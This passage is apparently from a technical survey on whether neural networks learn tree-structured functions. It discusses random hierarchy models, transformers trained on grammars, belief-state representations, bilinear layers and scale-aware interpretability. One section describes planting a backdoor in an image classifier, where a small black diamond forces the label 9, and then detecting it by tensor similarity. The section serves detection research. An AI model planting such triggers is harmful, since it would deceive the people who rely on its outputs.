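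They then added a penalty based on separation rank. If a function is a single product g(A)h(B), changing region B can rescale or reverse the function's gradient with respect to A, but cannot otherwise change its direction. The penalty discouraged this behaviour by comparing the gradients before and after replacing B with pixels from another image. Accuracy improved substantially with no change to the architecture. It also improved on a task that involves judging whether a dashed path connects two circles. So the network could represent the long-range dependence but had not learned it through ordinary training.

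In his thesis, Razin also reports that predictors of extremely low rank can fit standard image-recognition datasets. Together, these results make narrow links more plausible than the theorems about typical weights suggest. However, the theory covers only networks whose designer has chosen a tree, so it does not explain how a network without a built-in tree could find the right grouping.

### The random hierarchy model

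*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial classification tasks, to study how networks find a grouping. L levels of rules generate the data. Each of n_c classes can turn into any of m groups of s symbols, each of those symbols can turn into any of m groups of s lower-level symbols, and so on. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. The rules are random, except that two different symbols can't produce the same group. Each input therefore has s^L symbols and only one possible tree.

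A small example has two classes and v = 3, m = 2, s = 2 and L = 2.

| Class or symbol | Can turn into |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | PQ or PR |
| Class 2 | PP or RQ |
| P | ab or ca |
| Q | bb or ac |
| R | cc or ba |

Class 1 can turn into PQ, then P into ab and Q into bb, giving the string abbb. Each class has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings, so 16 of the 81 possible four-letter strings are valid. The pairs ab and ca are synonyms, because swapping one for the other never changes the class. A function that equals 1 on one class's strings and 0 on all others is a tree tensor network whose inner links have dimension at most 3, because each pair affects the function's value only through the symbol above it.

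A learner can find synonyms by counting. In this example, two-thirds of the strings that begin with ab belong to class 1. The same is true of ca, because both pairs come from P. Strings that begin with cc or ba always belong to class 2.

The same idea gives an estimate of how much data a network needs. In a large random hierarchy, the share of a group's appearances that fall in a given class typically differs from the average by a relative amount of about √(mv/m^L). With P training examples, each combination of class and group appears about P/(n_c·mv) times, so chance alone produces a relative error of about √(n_c·mv/P). The real differences become visible when the two are equal, at

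P* = n_c·m^L

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers and recorded how many examples they needed to bring the error below a tenth of that of random guessing. The results closely followed this formula. With n_c = m = v = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, it gives 4,096 examples, out of about 16.8 million possible inputs. Networks with only two layers needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. Deep fully connected networks gave results similar to those of the convolutional networks. Their design does not specify which inputs belong together, so they must have learned the grouping from the data.

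The researchers also measured how much a layer's activations change when one synonym replaces another, relative to the change between two unrelated inputs. This sensitivity dropped sharply at about the same number of examples. Layers from the second onward became insensitive to swaps of the lowest-level synonyms, layers from the third onward to swaps one level up, and so on. This is coarse-graining in a precise sense, because each layer discards which of m equivalent groups appeared and keeps the symbol they share.

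When s = 2 and n_c = m = v, as in many of these experiments, every string is valid. A low test error then means that the network's class decisions agree with a narrow tree on almost every input. In the small example, by contrast, a perfect classifier could give any answer on the 65 invalid strings. Experiments with no invalid strings are therefore unusually direct evidence that ordinary training can produce a tree-structured function.

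The result depends on the local clues. Cagnetta and colleagues removed these clues by building a version of the task in which every group is equally common in every class. With larger vocabularies, deep convolutional networks then stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Parity is a special case of this version, and its rank is only 2 across every split. A function can therefore fit a very narrow tree and still be practically impossible to learn by gradient descent. Even deep networks whose design matched the tree also needed far too many examples in the "lazy" regime, where training barely changes a network's initial features.

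For CIFAR-10's photographs, the formula gives between 1,000 and 30,000 examples if L = 3 and m is between 5 and 15. Cagnetta and colleagues note that modern networks need a comparable number. But they chose values of L and m that seemed reasonable rather than measuring them, so the agreement is weak evidence that photographs have such a hierarchy.

### From classification to prediction and generation

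Language models learn to predict text, without class labels. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), Cagnetta and Wyart extended the analysis to predicting the last symbol of a string. Their theory divides learning into stages, as Parley (2026) explains in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*. The last symbol is most strongly correlated with its nearest neighbours, so the network learns to use them first. Its correlations with more distant stretches are weaker and take more data to detect. Each stage lets the network represent a higher hidden symbol, which summarises a longer context.

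Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart used the random hierarchy model to study diffusion, a method of generating images by removing noise step by step. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* describes diffusion as one of the clearest cases of renormalisation-like behaviour in AI. Adding noise erases textures and edges before the overall composition, and the trained network restores them in reverse order. The training procedure imposes the sequence of noise levels, so the order in which details appear is weak evidence that the network's own layers form a hierarchy, and still weaker evidence for a tree.

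### Comparing transformers with exact inference

Classification accuracy does not show how a network treats uncertain cases. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer's probabilities with the exact ones. The data came from a binary tree with four levels, 16 leaves and four symbols. A single random table, used at every node, gave the probability that each symbol turns into each possible pair of symbols.

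The parameter k controlled how much of the hierarchy was present. With k = 0, the whole tree generated the data. For higher k, the symbols at level k depended directly on the root and were otherwise independent. The leaves then had their usual close correlations only within blocks of 2^(4−k) leaves, so k = 2 gave blocks of four and k = 4 left no blocks.

For such data, the belief propagation algorithm finds the exact probability of any hidden or missing symbol. Each node passes up a list of four numbers, which are the probabilities of the leaves beneath it given each symbol the node could be. Combining the lists from two sibling nodes with the table of rules gives their parent's list. A pass back down the tree then brings information from the rest of the sequence to a missing leaf. Apart from the last step, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, this amounts to contracting a tree tensor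 network with bond dimension 4.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to identify the root or to fill in one missing leaf. With enough data, both reached the accuracy of exact inference. When the researchers tested models on data with a different k, the accuracy matched that of belief propagation using the training k, even though this was no longer the best strategy. This is good evidence that the models had learned something equivalent to exact inference on their training data, and not just a rule that happened to score well.

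The network's probabilities also matched the exact values. For a missing leaf, the two remained strongly correlated even when the input was a uniformly random sequence, although with more scatter. Random inputs matter because separation rank also depends on sequences that the tree would never generate. However, a strong correlation does not guarantee a small error, and the experiment did not measure ranks.

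During training, the models' predictions first resembled those of belief propagation using only the lowest levels of the tree, then using progressively more levels. Their final attention patterns also followed the tree, with early layers connecting neighbouring leaves and later layers connecting larger blocks. Given the activations at a single leaf, a small additional network, called a probe, could accurately identify that leaf's ancestors up to the same level as the layer those activations came from. It was less accurate for higher ancestors.

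Belief propagation needs about eight steps to go up and down a four-level tree, but the transformers had only four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues showed that four layers can be enough if each leaf stores extra numbers that let the upward and downward calculations run at the same time. They designed this solution by hand and do not claim that training finds exactly the same one. They also used the same tree for every sequence, which is a much simpler setting than language modeling.

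### Grammars with varying trees

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 on context-free grammars whose trees vary from string to string. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three others, and the strings can be up to 729 tokens long. The hardest grammar has only three symbols at each level below the root, so a short stretch of tokens often fits several parses. The models still learned to complete strings correctly most of the time.

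The researchers then trained linear probes to recover the hidden symbols above each token. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the hardest grammar for a GPT-2 with a newer position encoding, DeBERTa (a transformer trained to fill in missing tokens) and an untrained GPT-2.

| Level of the hidden symbol | Trained GPT-2 | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the tokens | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
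| One level higher | 97.7% | 99.6% | 49.9% |
| Two levels higher | 95.2% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| Three levels higher | 93.3% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Just below the root | 94.2% | 77.5% | 68.6% |

A probe can identify the highest symbols 68.6% of the time from the random features of an untrained model, so only the improvement over this figure reflects what a trained model learned. DeBERTa improves on it only slightly for these symbols. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can usually fill in a missing token from about 20 tokens around it, without parsing the whole string.

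In the GPT-2 models, the activations at or next to a phrase's last token were enough to identify its hidden symbol. These tokens also attended more to the ends of adjacent phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to dynamic programming, which parses a string by storing results for short stretches and combining them into longer ones.

The attention patterns are less conclusive than they look, because a model can encode the grammar's hidden symbols without attention that follows the tree. The researchers also trained a version whose attention was fixed in advance and averaged over past tokens in windows of various lengths. It could not direct attention to the ends of phrases, but probes recovered the highest symbols from it with 93.5% accuracy. However, the models with flexible relative attention predicted the hardest grammar's probabilities more accurately.

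Unlike in a tree, later tokens in a transformer can also attend directly to the tokens in a phrase, not just to its summary. So even if a model stores a good summary at the end of a phrase, it may still use the individual tokens.

According to *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), such studies do not explain how training produces a parsing algorithm or how much data it takes. Parley studied the training process using a version of the random hierarchy model in which each symbol can expand into two or three symbols. With three levels, this produces sentences of 8 to 27 symbols, with 1,872 possible tree shapes.

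The vocabulary had eight symbols per level, and each symbol had two rules for pairs and 16 for triples, which made the grammar locally ambiguous. If a sentence ends in abc, those three symbols may form a triple, or bc may be a pair that happens to follow a. Parley calculated that a model predicting the final symbol from only the last two visible symbols should have a loss of about 1.21 nats, or 0.69 nats if it also knew that the sentence ended in a triple. The transformers' loss levelled off near 1.21 nats and later fell to 0.69, when a probe could identify the hidden symbol above the preceding triple. The loss fell further as the models learned to represent higher symbols.

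Parley's test sentences used only triples. A sentence in the varied training data has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of using only triples, so the models had to apply the rules to a tree shape they had hardly seen.

What each layer did depended strongly on whether the tree varied between sentences. When every training sentence used the same tree, a three-layer transformer worked through one level of the tree per layer. After layer k, a probe could predict the final symbol as well as k levels of rules allow. When the tree varied, three layers never reached the best possible loss, even in long runs with wider networks. In models with 6 and 12 layers, information about the highest hidden symbol appeared around the middle of the network, and the second half gradually improved the prediction.

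This resembles the inside–outside algorithm, which extends belief propagation to sentences whose tree is unknown. The algorithm first works upward, considering every stretch of text as a possible phrase, and then works down to rule out phrases that do not fit the rest of the sentence. A layer's depth therefore corresponds to scale only in the first half of the network, if at all. The algorithm also adds up the probabilities of many trees, so a model that implements it need not fit any single narrow tree, even though a tree generated each sentence.

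### Chains, mixtures and independent factors

If transformers learn trees because their data contain trees, other kinds of data should produce other structures. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this with hidden Markov models, which correspond to chains of tensors. An ideal observer of such a process keeps a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Each new token x updates the belief η to

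η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·1)

where T(x) is a matrix of transition probabilities, and the denominator adds up the entries of ηT(x) so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Repeated updates contract the chain from left to right, and the number of hidden states is its bond dimension.

One of their processes has three hidden states, so a belief about it assigns a probability to each state and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. These points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token, then used a linear map from 64 activations in its final layer to the three probabilities and found the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

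In another process, each group of three tokens consists of two random bits and a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. No single layer of the trained transformer contained all these distinctions, but a linear map could recover them from all the layers together. Using every layer gives the map more inputs, which makes a good fit easier. Even so, the result suggests that looking in only one layer could miss part of the network's summary of a text.

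Real training data also mix many sources. Ray, Riechers and Shai trained transformers on sequences from two hidden Markov models, with one chosen at random for each sequence. An observer must infer both which source is active and its current state. Each model has three hidden states, so the combined belief has six probabilities, and the combined bond dimension is the sum of the two chains' bond dimensions. A linear map recovered these beliefs from the trained model with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained one. The pattern was clearest when the initial weights were small, which also strengthens the bias towards low rank in arithmetic circuits.

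When several independent processes run at once, their bond dimensions multiply. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five such processes into single tokens from a vocabulary of 433. Each process had a three-dimensional hidden state, so a chain for all five needs a bond dimension of 3^5 = 243. Representing the joint belief directly would take 242 dimensions, because its 243 entries must add up to 1. Tracking each process separately takes only two dimensions per process, or ten in total.

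After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations. The five processes occupied nearly perpendicular sets of directions. A model with 480 activations per token also tended to represent the processes separately, although it had ample room to represent them jointly.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't be sure whether a given token reflects all five processes or none, so tracking the processes separately now loses information. The transformers still learned the ten-dimensional representation early in training. When the noise was strong, their representations later expanded into more dimensions, which improved their predictions. The transformers therefore seem biased toward representing the factors separately, even when this makes their predictions worse for a while.

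The number of active dimensions is a poor estimate of bond dimension, because ten numbers can specify a belief that a tensor network would need 243 channels to represent.

### Evidence from natural language

All the transformers described so far learned from artificial data, and most were small. Evidence about models of natural language comes mainly from probes. Allen-Zhu and Li describe earlier work by Hewitt and Manning, who compared BERT's activations with distances between words in a parse tree. Later studies used other probes to argue that BERT-like models approximate context-free grammars. Parley reports a 2024 finding by Diego-Simón and colleagues that the relative direction between two words' activations encodes their grammatical relation.

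Parley also sees a resemblance between language models and the transformers trained on varying trees. In earlier studies, the first layers of language models mostly encoded local and surface-level information, and later layers combined it into more abstract representations. In 2026, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues traced the computation in large language models and found that the later layers gradually refine the output. This fits Parley's view that the first half of the network builds summaries and the second half uses them. It would also fit many other designs, because almost any deep network has to collect information before it can finish a prediction.

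A successful probe shows that information about syntax is present, but the model may not use it. In a sentence such as "the keys to the cabinet are here", a probe might correctly identify "keys" as the subject while the model chooses the verb using some other cue. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers would have to change its representation of the subject and check whether the verb changes. A change would show that the model uses this one grammatical relation, but not that a phrase affects the rest of the text only through a narrow summary.

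Models may also be able to learn English syntax without building a full tree. Allen-Zhu and Li found that versions of GPT-2 with only about 100,000 parameters could learn, with good accuracy, a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences. Sentences from this grammar averaged 28 tokens, and a few neighbouring symbols often determined the phrase they belonged to. The artificial grammars needed much larger models because their designers had removed most of these local cues. A language model trained on ordinary text can use such cues far more often, so its skill with grammar is weaker evidence of a learned tree than the same skill on an artificial grammar.

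## What the claim implies for reading a network's internals, 2024 to 2026

A probe can recover syntax from a network that does nothing like building a tree. An approximate tree makes more specific predictions, which experiments could contradict. Suppose that a narrow tree over the words of a text closely reproduces a network's output f. Let B be the words in one branch and C all the other words. Then

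f(B,C) ≈ g1(B)h1(C) + g2(B)h2(C) + … + gD(B)hD(C)

where D is the bond dimension of the link above the branch.

This formula describes the function, but a network may compute that function in some other way. For example, a narrow tree fits the parity of eight bits exactly, but a network could memorise the parity of all 256 settings without computing the parity of the first four bits. Predicting activations from the formula therefore also requires assuming that the network computes the formula's summaries.

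### What an approximate tree predicts

The formula limits storage because the block, however many words it contains, affects the output only through the D numbers g1(B) to gD(B). A researcher can refute the formula for a given D by finding D + 1 versions of the block and D + 1 versions of the rest whose table of outputs has rank D + 1, with no singular value small enough to ignore.

A model that can copy text is hard to approximate with a narrow tree. Suppose a prompt contains three arbitrary tokens and asks the model to repeat them. A model that does this reliably gives the second list a high probability only if it matches the first, so a table of these probabilities, with a row for each first list and a column for each second list, is close to an identity matrix. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 127 trillion possible lists, and the table's singular values are all about equal. A link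 between the two lists would therefore need a dimension of about 13 trillion to capture a tenth of the sum of their squares. This means that a narrow tree in word order can't approximate such a model over all possible inputs. It might still do so on ordinary text, which repeats arbitrary strings less often.

Two versions of a block with the same D summary numbers should also be interchangeable in every context. An experimenter can test this without knowing the numbers. If D contexts and D versions of the block give a table of outputs with rank D, the outputs in those contexts determine any version's summary, so two versions that match in all D contexts must match everywhere. "The big dog" and "the large dog" might match in hundreds of contexts and then differ when a later question is about the number of letters in the second word. For an approximate tree, the match is also approximate, and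 small differences can grow if some of the chosen contexts are nearly redundant.

If a network works like a tree tensor network, it should combine two parts of its input only at their common ancestor in the tree. In a transformer, this would mean that later words draw on a finished phrase through its summary rather than its separate words. If the summary is at the phrase's last token, an experimenter can test this by stopping later tokens from attending to the phrase's other tokens. If the network's predictions became much worse, that would show that it also combines words outside the tree. Blocking attention can itself worsen predictions because it produces activations unlike those in training, so the experimenter should compare the result with the effect of blocking an equal number of connections elsewhere.

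The prediction that depth tracks scale is the least secure, because the formula has no term for layers. It would fail if a network combined two distant passages several layers before it combined the words within either of them. In the experiments on artificial grammars, the network's layers followed the levels of the tree when the tree was fixed, but only the first half of the network did when the tree varied. Even if the prediction failed, the network's function could still be tree-structured.

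### Measuring the rank across a split

An experimenter can test the formula directly by computing singular values. They choose two groups of words, collect several versions of each, and run the network on every pairing while keeping any other words fixed. Recording one output, such as the score for a particular next word, gives a matrix with a row for each version of the first group and a column for each version of the second. The matrix's effective rank is the number of singular values needed to approximate it to a chosen accuracy. The experimenter then repeats the measurement with groups that cut across the proposed tree, for which the tree allows higher ranks.

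In this invented example, a network scores reviews such as "The food was very good and the service was not bad". Four words vary, two in each half of the sentence. The first is "very" or "not", and the second is "good" or "bad". The proposed tree joins the two words about the food and the two about the service, then joins the halves. The scores in the table are made up.

| Food | Service: very good | Service: not bad | Service: very bad | Service: not good |
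|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 9.2 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| not bad | 8.8 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| very bad | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| not good | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Each score is close to the product of one factor per phrase, 3 if the phrase is favourable and 1 if it is unfavourable. The network also adds 0.2 if both phrases start with the same word ("very" or "not") and subtracts 0.2 otherwise. Rearranging the same 16 scores into new matrices tests the other ways of pairing the four words.

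| Groups | Singular values | Effective rank with 1% of the squared weight discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Words 1 and 2, words 3 and 4 | 20, 0.8, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Words 1 and 3, words 2 and 4 | 16.0, 8.0, 8.0, 4.0 | 4 |
| Words 1 and 4, words 2 and 3 | 16.0, 8.4, 7.6, 4.0 | 4 |

The exact rank for the proposed tree is 2, but the second singular value accounts for only 0.16% of the squared weight. The other groupings need all four singular values, so the proposed tree clearly scores better.

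Rank is harder to estimate for real text because no sample covers every possibility. A matrix with 1,000 rows and columns cannot have a rank above 1,000, so an estimate is credible only if it stops rising as the sample grows. A sample can also miss a dependence altogether. In the copying task, 1,000 random lists on each side would almost certainly include no matching pair, so nearly all the probabilities in the table would be near zero.

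One remedy is to cut 1,000 real passages in half and pair every first half with every second half. But only 1,000 of the million pairings are genuine, and the others may join half a recipe to half a court ruling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network scores every genuine pair 2 and every mismatched pair 1. One singular value is 1,001 and the other 999 are 1. The first accounts for 99.9% of the squared weight, so at a tolerance of 1% the effective rank is 1. But the best rank-1 table scores every pair 1.001, which erases the difference between genuine and mismatched text. Subtracting the average score before the decomposition removes the largest singular value and leaves the other 999. Templates like the restaurant reviews avoid most nonsensical pairings but cover a much narrower range of text.

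The measured rank can also depend on whether the output is a probability or a log-probability, because a product uv has rank 1 while its logarithm, log u + log v, usually has rank 2. Neighbouring words tend to be closely related, so almost any unbroken stretch of words will have a lower rank than a scattered set. Comparing a phrase with a stretch of the same length that starts a word or two later is therefore a better test of whether the network follows the phrase's boundaries.

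### Bilinear layers and tensor transformers

Networks that only multiply and add have explicit polynomial formulas, so researchers can study some of their properties from the weights without sampling inputs. In a bilinear layer, each output has the form

Σ Q_ij x_i x_j

where the matrix Q gives the strength of the interaction between every pair of inputs. Different matrices can describe the same function. For example, the output 3x1x2 could come from a single entry of 3, or from entries of 1 for x1x2 and 2 for x2x1. Averaging Q with its transpose gives two entries of 1.5 in both cases and removes the ambiguity.

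An eigendecomposition of the averaged matrix then writes the output as a weighted sum of squares. Here it gives

3x1x2 = 0.75(x1 + x2)² − 0.75(x1 − x2)²

so the layer compares the input with two patterns. As Riggs (2026) recounts in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, earlier researchers found that a few such patterns dominate in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They used the patterns to construct misleading inputs, detect overfitting and trace small circuits from the weights alone. A rectifier does not allow this, because one input's effect depends on whether the other inputs have switched the unit on.

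A transformer also needs a replacement for softmax, such as bilinear attention, which multiplies two sets of raw attention scores entry by entry. Riggs trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each on web text, one for each combination of ordinary or bilinear attention with ordinary or bilinear layers. Switching to bilinear layers made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss.

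That figure is uncertain because the models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters, and Riggs assumed that every version took equally long per step, although ordinary attention ran faster on optimised software. His estimate runs from 15% worse to 10% better. Smaller models did much worse with the bilinear parts, which he attributes to training code tuned for ordinary attention at that size. The models also normalise some of the inputs to attention, so a small part of each model is not a tensor network.

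Bilinear attention has an advantage on long texts because the computation it needs can grow in proportion to the text's length rather than the square of the length. But it is less expressive than softmax attention, because its table of attention scores between positions has a limited rank and softmax's does not. Each set of scores has a rank of at most d, the width of an attention head, so their entry-by-entry product has a rank of at most d². For a head of width 64, the limit is 4,096 however long the text is. This rank is different from the separation rank of the model's output.

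### Comparing networks through their weights

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the tensor form to measure how similar two networks are. Cosine similarity takes the inner product of two lists of numbers (multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results) and divides it by the product of the lists' Euclidean norms. Their tensor similarity applies the same calculation to the large tensors that describe the two networks. With a suitable weighting of the entries, the inner product of the two tensors equals the average inner product of the networks' outputs on random inputs from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

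The tensor of a deep network is far too large to write out, but its tree structure makes it practical to compare two networks. Starting from the inputs, the method computes the inner product between every hidden unit of one network and every hidden unit of the other, layer by layer. Each step uses only that layer's weights and the results from the layer below, so a network with twelve bilinear layers takes twelve steps. However, the leaves of the tree are copies of the whole input, so the measure does not test whether separate words combine in a tree.

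A similarity of 1 should mean that two networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor. That guarantee requires averaging over every reordering of the input copies, which would destroy the tree in a deep network. The method therefore reorders copies only within each layer, so it can miss some equivalent networks. For example, one network might compute pq and square it, while another computes p² and q² and multiplies them. Both outputs are p²q², but the calculation for bilinear layers gives a similarity of 0, because pq has an inner product of 0 with both p² and q². The problem is probably smaller for successive checkpoints of one network, which tend to build their outputs in similar ways.

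Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a network's behaviour when a trigger appears. They trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on photographs of house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to a tenth of the images and labelling all of those 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then compared checkpoints from before and after they added the trigger. The table shows how much more similar two checkpoints were when they came from the same period than when they came from different ones.

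| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensor for digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images works best, but an auditor would have to know the trigger. Tensor similarity requires no images. An auditor would not know in advance that digit 9 was the target, but could check the parts for all ten digits.

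In another experiment, the classifier learned digit 9 and then continued training without it. Tensor similarity then grouped it with networks that had never seen a 9, and the part for digit 9 accounted for almost all of the change. Similarity between checkpoints also showed that a network learning to add numbers modulo 113 kept reorganising after its accuracy on unseen sums had jumped to 100%.

The largest test used a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, built only from bilinear attention and trained on about 3.9 billion tokens. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several sharp transitions, while other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The experiment did not establish what changed at those transitions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrated detecting changes more thoroughly than attributing them to particular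 components. Gaussian inputs also differ greatly from real text, so a transition may partly reflect behaviour that real text would never trigger. Including such behaviour is useful for finding backdoors but less so for explaining ordinary predictions.

### Structure inside a weight matrix

Researchers can also apply tensor networks to ordinary models by approximating one weight matrix at a time. In *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, Hamreras, Singh and Orús describe how to turn a matrix into a chain of tensors. For a 16-by-16 matrix, writing each row and column number as four binary digits gives a tensor with eight two-valued indices. A singular value decomposition separates the first row digit and first column digit from the rest, and the number of singular values kept is the first bond dimension. Repeating the step on the remainder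 gives the rest of the chain.

These bond dimensions are unrelated to the matrix's ordinary rank. The 16-by-16 identity matrix has rank 16, but its chain has bond dimension 1 because each output digit equals the matching input digit. A low-rank matrix, conversely, can have large bond dimensions.

Hamreras, Singh and Orús suggest that the links carry their own features. They show that the chain is equivalent to a stack of sparse layers connected by the links, and propose studying these new activations for interpretability. These links lie inside a single layer, not between words. However, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse into a link leaves the layer unchanged, so a single number on the link has no fixed meaning. The summaries g1(B) to gD(B) have the same ambiguity. In both cases, a researcher can be more confident about how wide a link must be than about which concept one of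 its numbers represents.

### Scale-aware interpretability

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* proposes studying summaries at different scales without assuming that they form a tree. It distinguishes implicit renormalisation, the coarse-graining a network does during training or while processing an input, from explicit renormalisation, which researchers apply to a trained network. They might do this by grouping neurons, keeping only the strongest patterns of activation, or training a sparse autoencoder. Both kinds have a cutoff, the finest level of detail they represent. Greenspan and colleagues argue that a tool's cutoff should be no finer than the network's own, so that researchers do not interpret distinctions the network never learned.

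An explicit method would take a set of features, a scale, and one or more behaviours to preserve within a stated error. It would return a smaller set of features, rank them by importance, and bound the effect of what it left out. Such a bound is possible only if the discarded detail has little effect, a property that Greenspan and colleagues call separation of scales. They consider a probabilistic version more achievable than a strict one.

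A tree with known singular values would provide a bound of this kind. Across one link, discarding every term after the first D changes any entry of the table by at most the next singular value. In the restaurant example, keeping one term guarantees an error of at most 0.8, and the largest actual error is 0.2. In the example with 1,000 passages, the bound is 1 and the error on genuine pairs is 0.999, so the bound reveals a failure that the 1% tolerance hid. But the bound covers only inputs in the table, so a table built from a sample of texts provides no guarantee for other texts.

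Most ways of coarse-graining do not separate scales. Even in the two-dimensional Ising magnet, discarding some of the spins creates interactions between remaining spins that are far apart. Researchers can delete those interactions to keep the description local, but its predictions are then no longer exact.

Greenspan and colleagues suggest several reasons why discarding fine detail might damage a network's performance. The method may use the wrong scale, a cutoff at the wrong resolution, or a wrong estimate of how much detail the computation needs. The discarded detail may also include what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant feature, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour. A similar mistake could be serious in the backdoor experiment, where the small black diamond determines the label but never appears in clean images, so a summary fitted to those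 images could easily discard it.

The agenda does not yet include a method with these guarantees. Greenspan and colleagues propose first building a toy network whose true hierarchy is known, then a general tool for real models. They warn that the tool may require too much computation for the largest models and that guarantees from idealised cases may weaken in practice.

### Feature splitting

Sparse autoencoders are the agenda's main example of adjustable resolution. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a feature for scientists that splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. They compare this to physical quantities that look identical at a coarse scale but separate at a finer one.

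The 2025 call for collaborators, *Opportunity space renormalization for AI safety*, asks whether splitting reflects a scale natural to the model or only an arbitrary way of labelling concepts. Greenspan and colleagues lean towards the first, citing two variants of the method. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries of increasing size, and the smallest learn the broadest features. Matching-pursuit autoencoders select features one at a time, each to capture what the earlier ones missed, and the early features tend to be broad.

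This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both methods reward broad features first. Each item in a small dictionary has to cover many cases, whatever the network does. Points spread evenly along a line have no hierarchy, but dividing them into two groups and then into four would also split each half in two. Different autoencoders can also find different features in the same network. A better test would check separation of scales directly, by replacing the Einstein feature with the Turing feature and seeing whether behaviour that depends only on the person being a scientist stays the same.

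Greenspan and colleagues distinguish hierarchy within each input, where parts contain smaller parts, from hierarchy among examples, where broad groups contain narrower ones. Grouping Einstein and Turing as scientists is an example of the second kind, and it doesn't depend on any text mentioning them together. The claim about tree tensor networks concerns the first kind. Even if a network's features formed a hierarchy, that hierarchy would not be a tree over the words of a text, and the network could still combine words in ways that require very wide links.

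### Attention and the missing scale

When the roadmap for this agenda appeared on a forum in March 2025, one reader doubted that renormalisation would work for networks designed to mix information from many scales, and gave full attention as a possible example. The agenda's authors agreed that a theory of attention would be non-local in the input, but they did not think this ruled out the approach, because physicists also study systems with long-range interactions, and two tokens far apart in a text may be close by some other measure.

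The same reader objected that renormalisation cannot be run backwards, since many detailed systems can produce the same coarse behaviour. The authors replied that they wanted to find out which coarse descriptions match the network's own representations, not to reverse renormalisation.

The agenda's missing scale was already a problem in *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post in the same series, which lists width, depth and a characteristic scale of the data as competing candidates. The direction of the process is also unsettled. Another reader argued that a network must move from fine detail to coarse summaries, because it discards noise to reach a label. According to the reply, this is true of a network processing an input, but layers may also refine features, and training moves the other way, from a simple description of the data to a more detailed one.

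The authors' reply about attention is a reasonable defence of renormalisation in general, but it does not justify a narrow tree that follows word order, because such a tree cannot represent many independent interactions between distant words.
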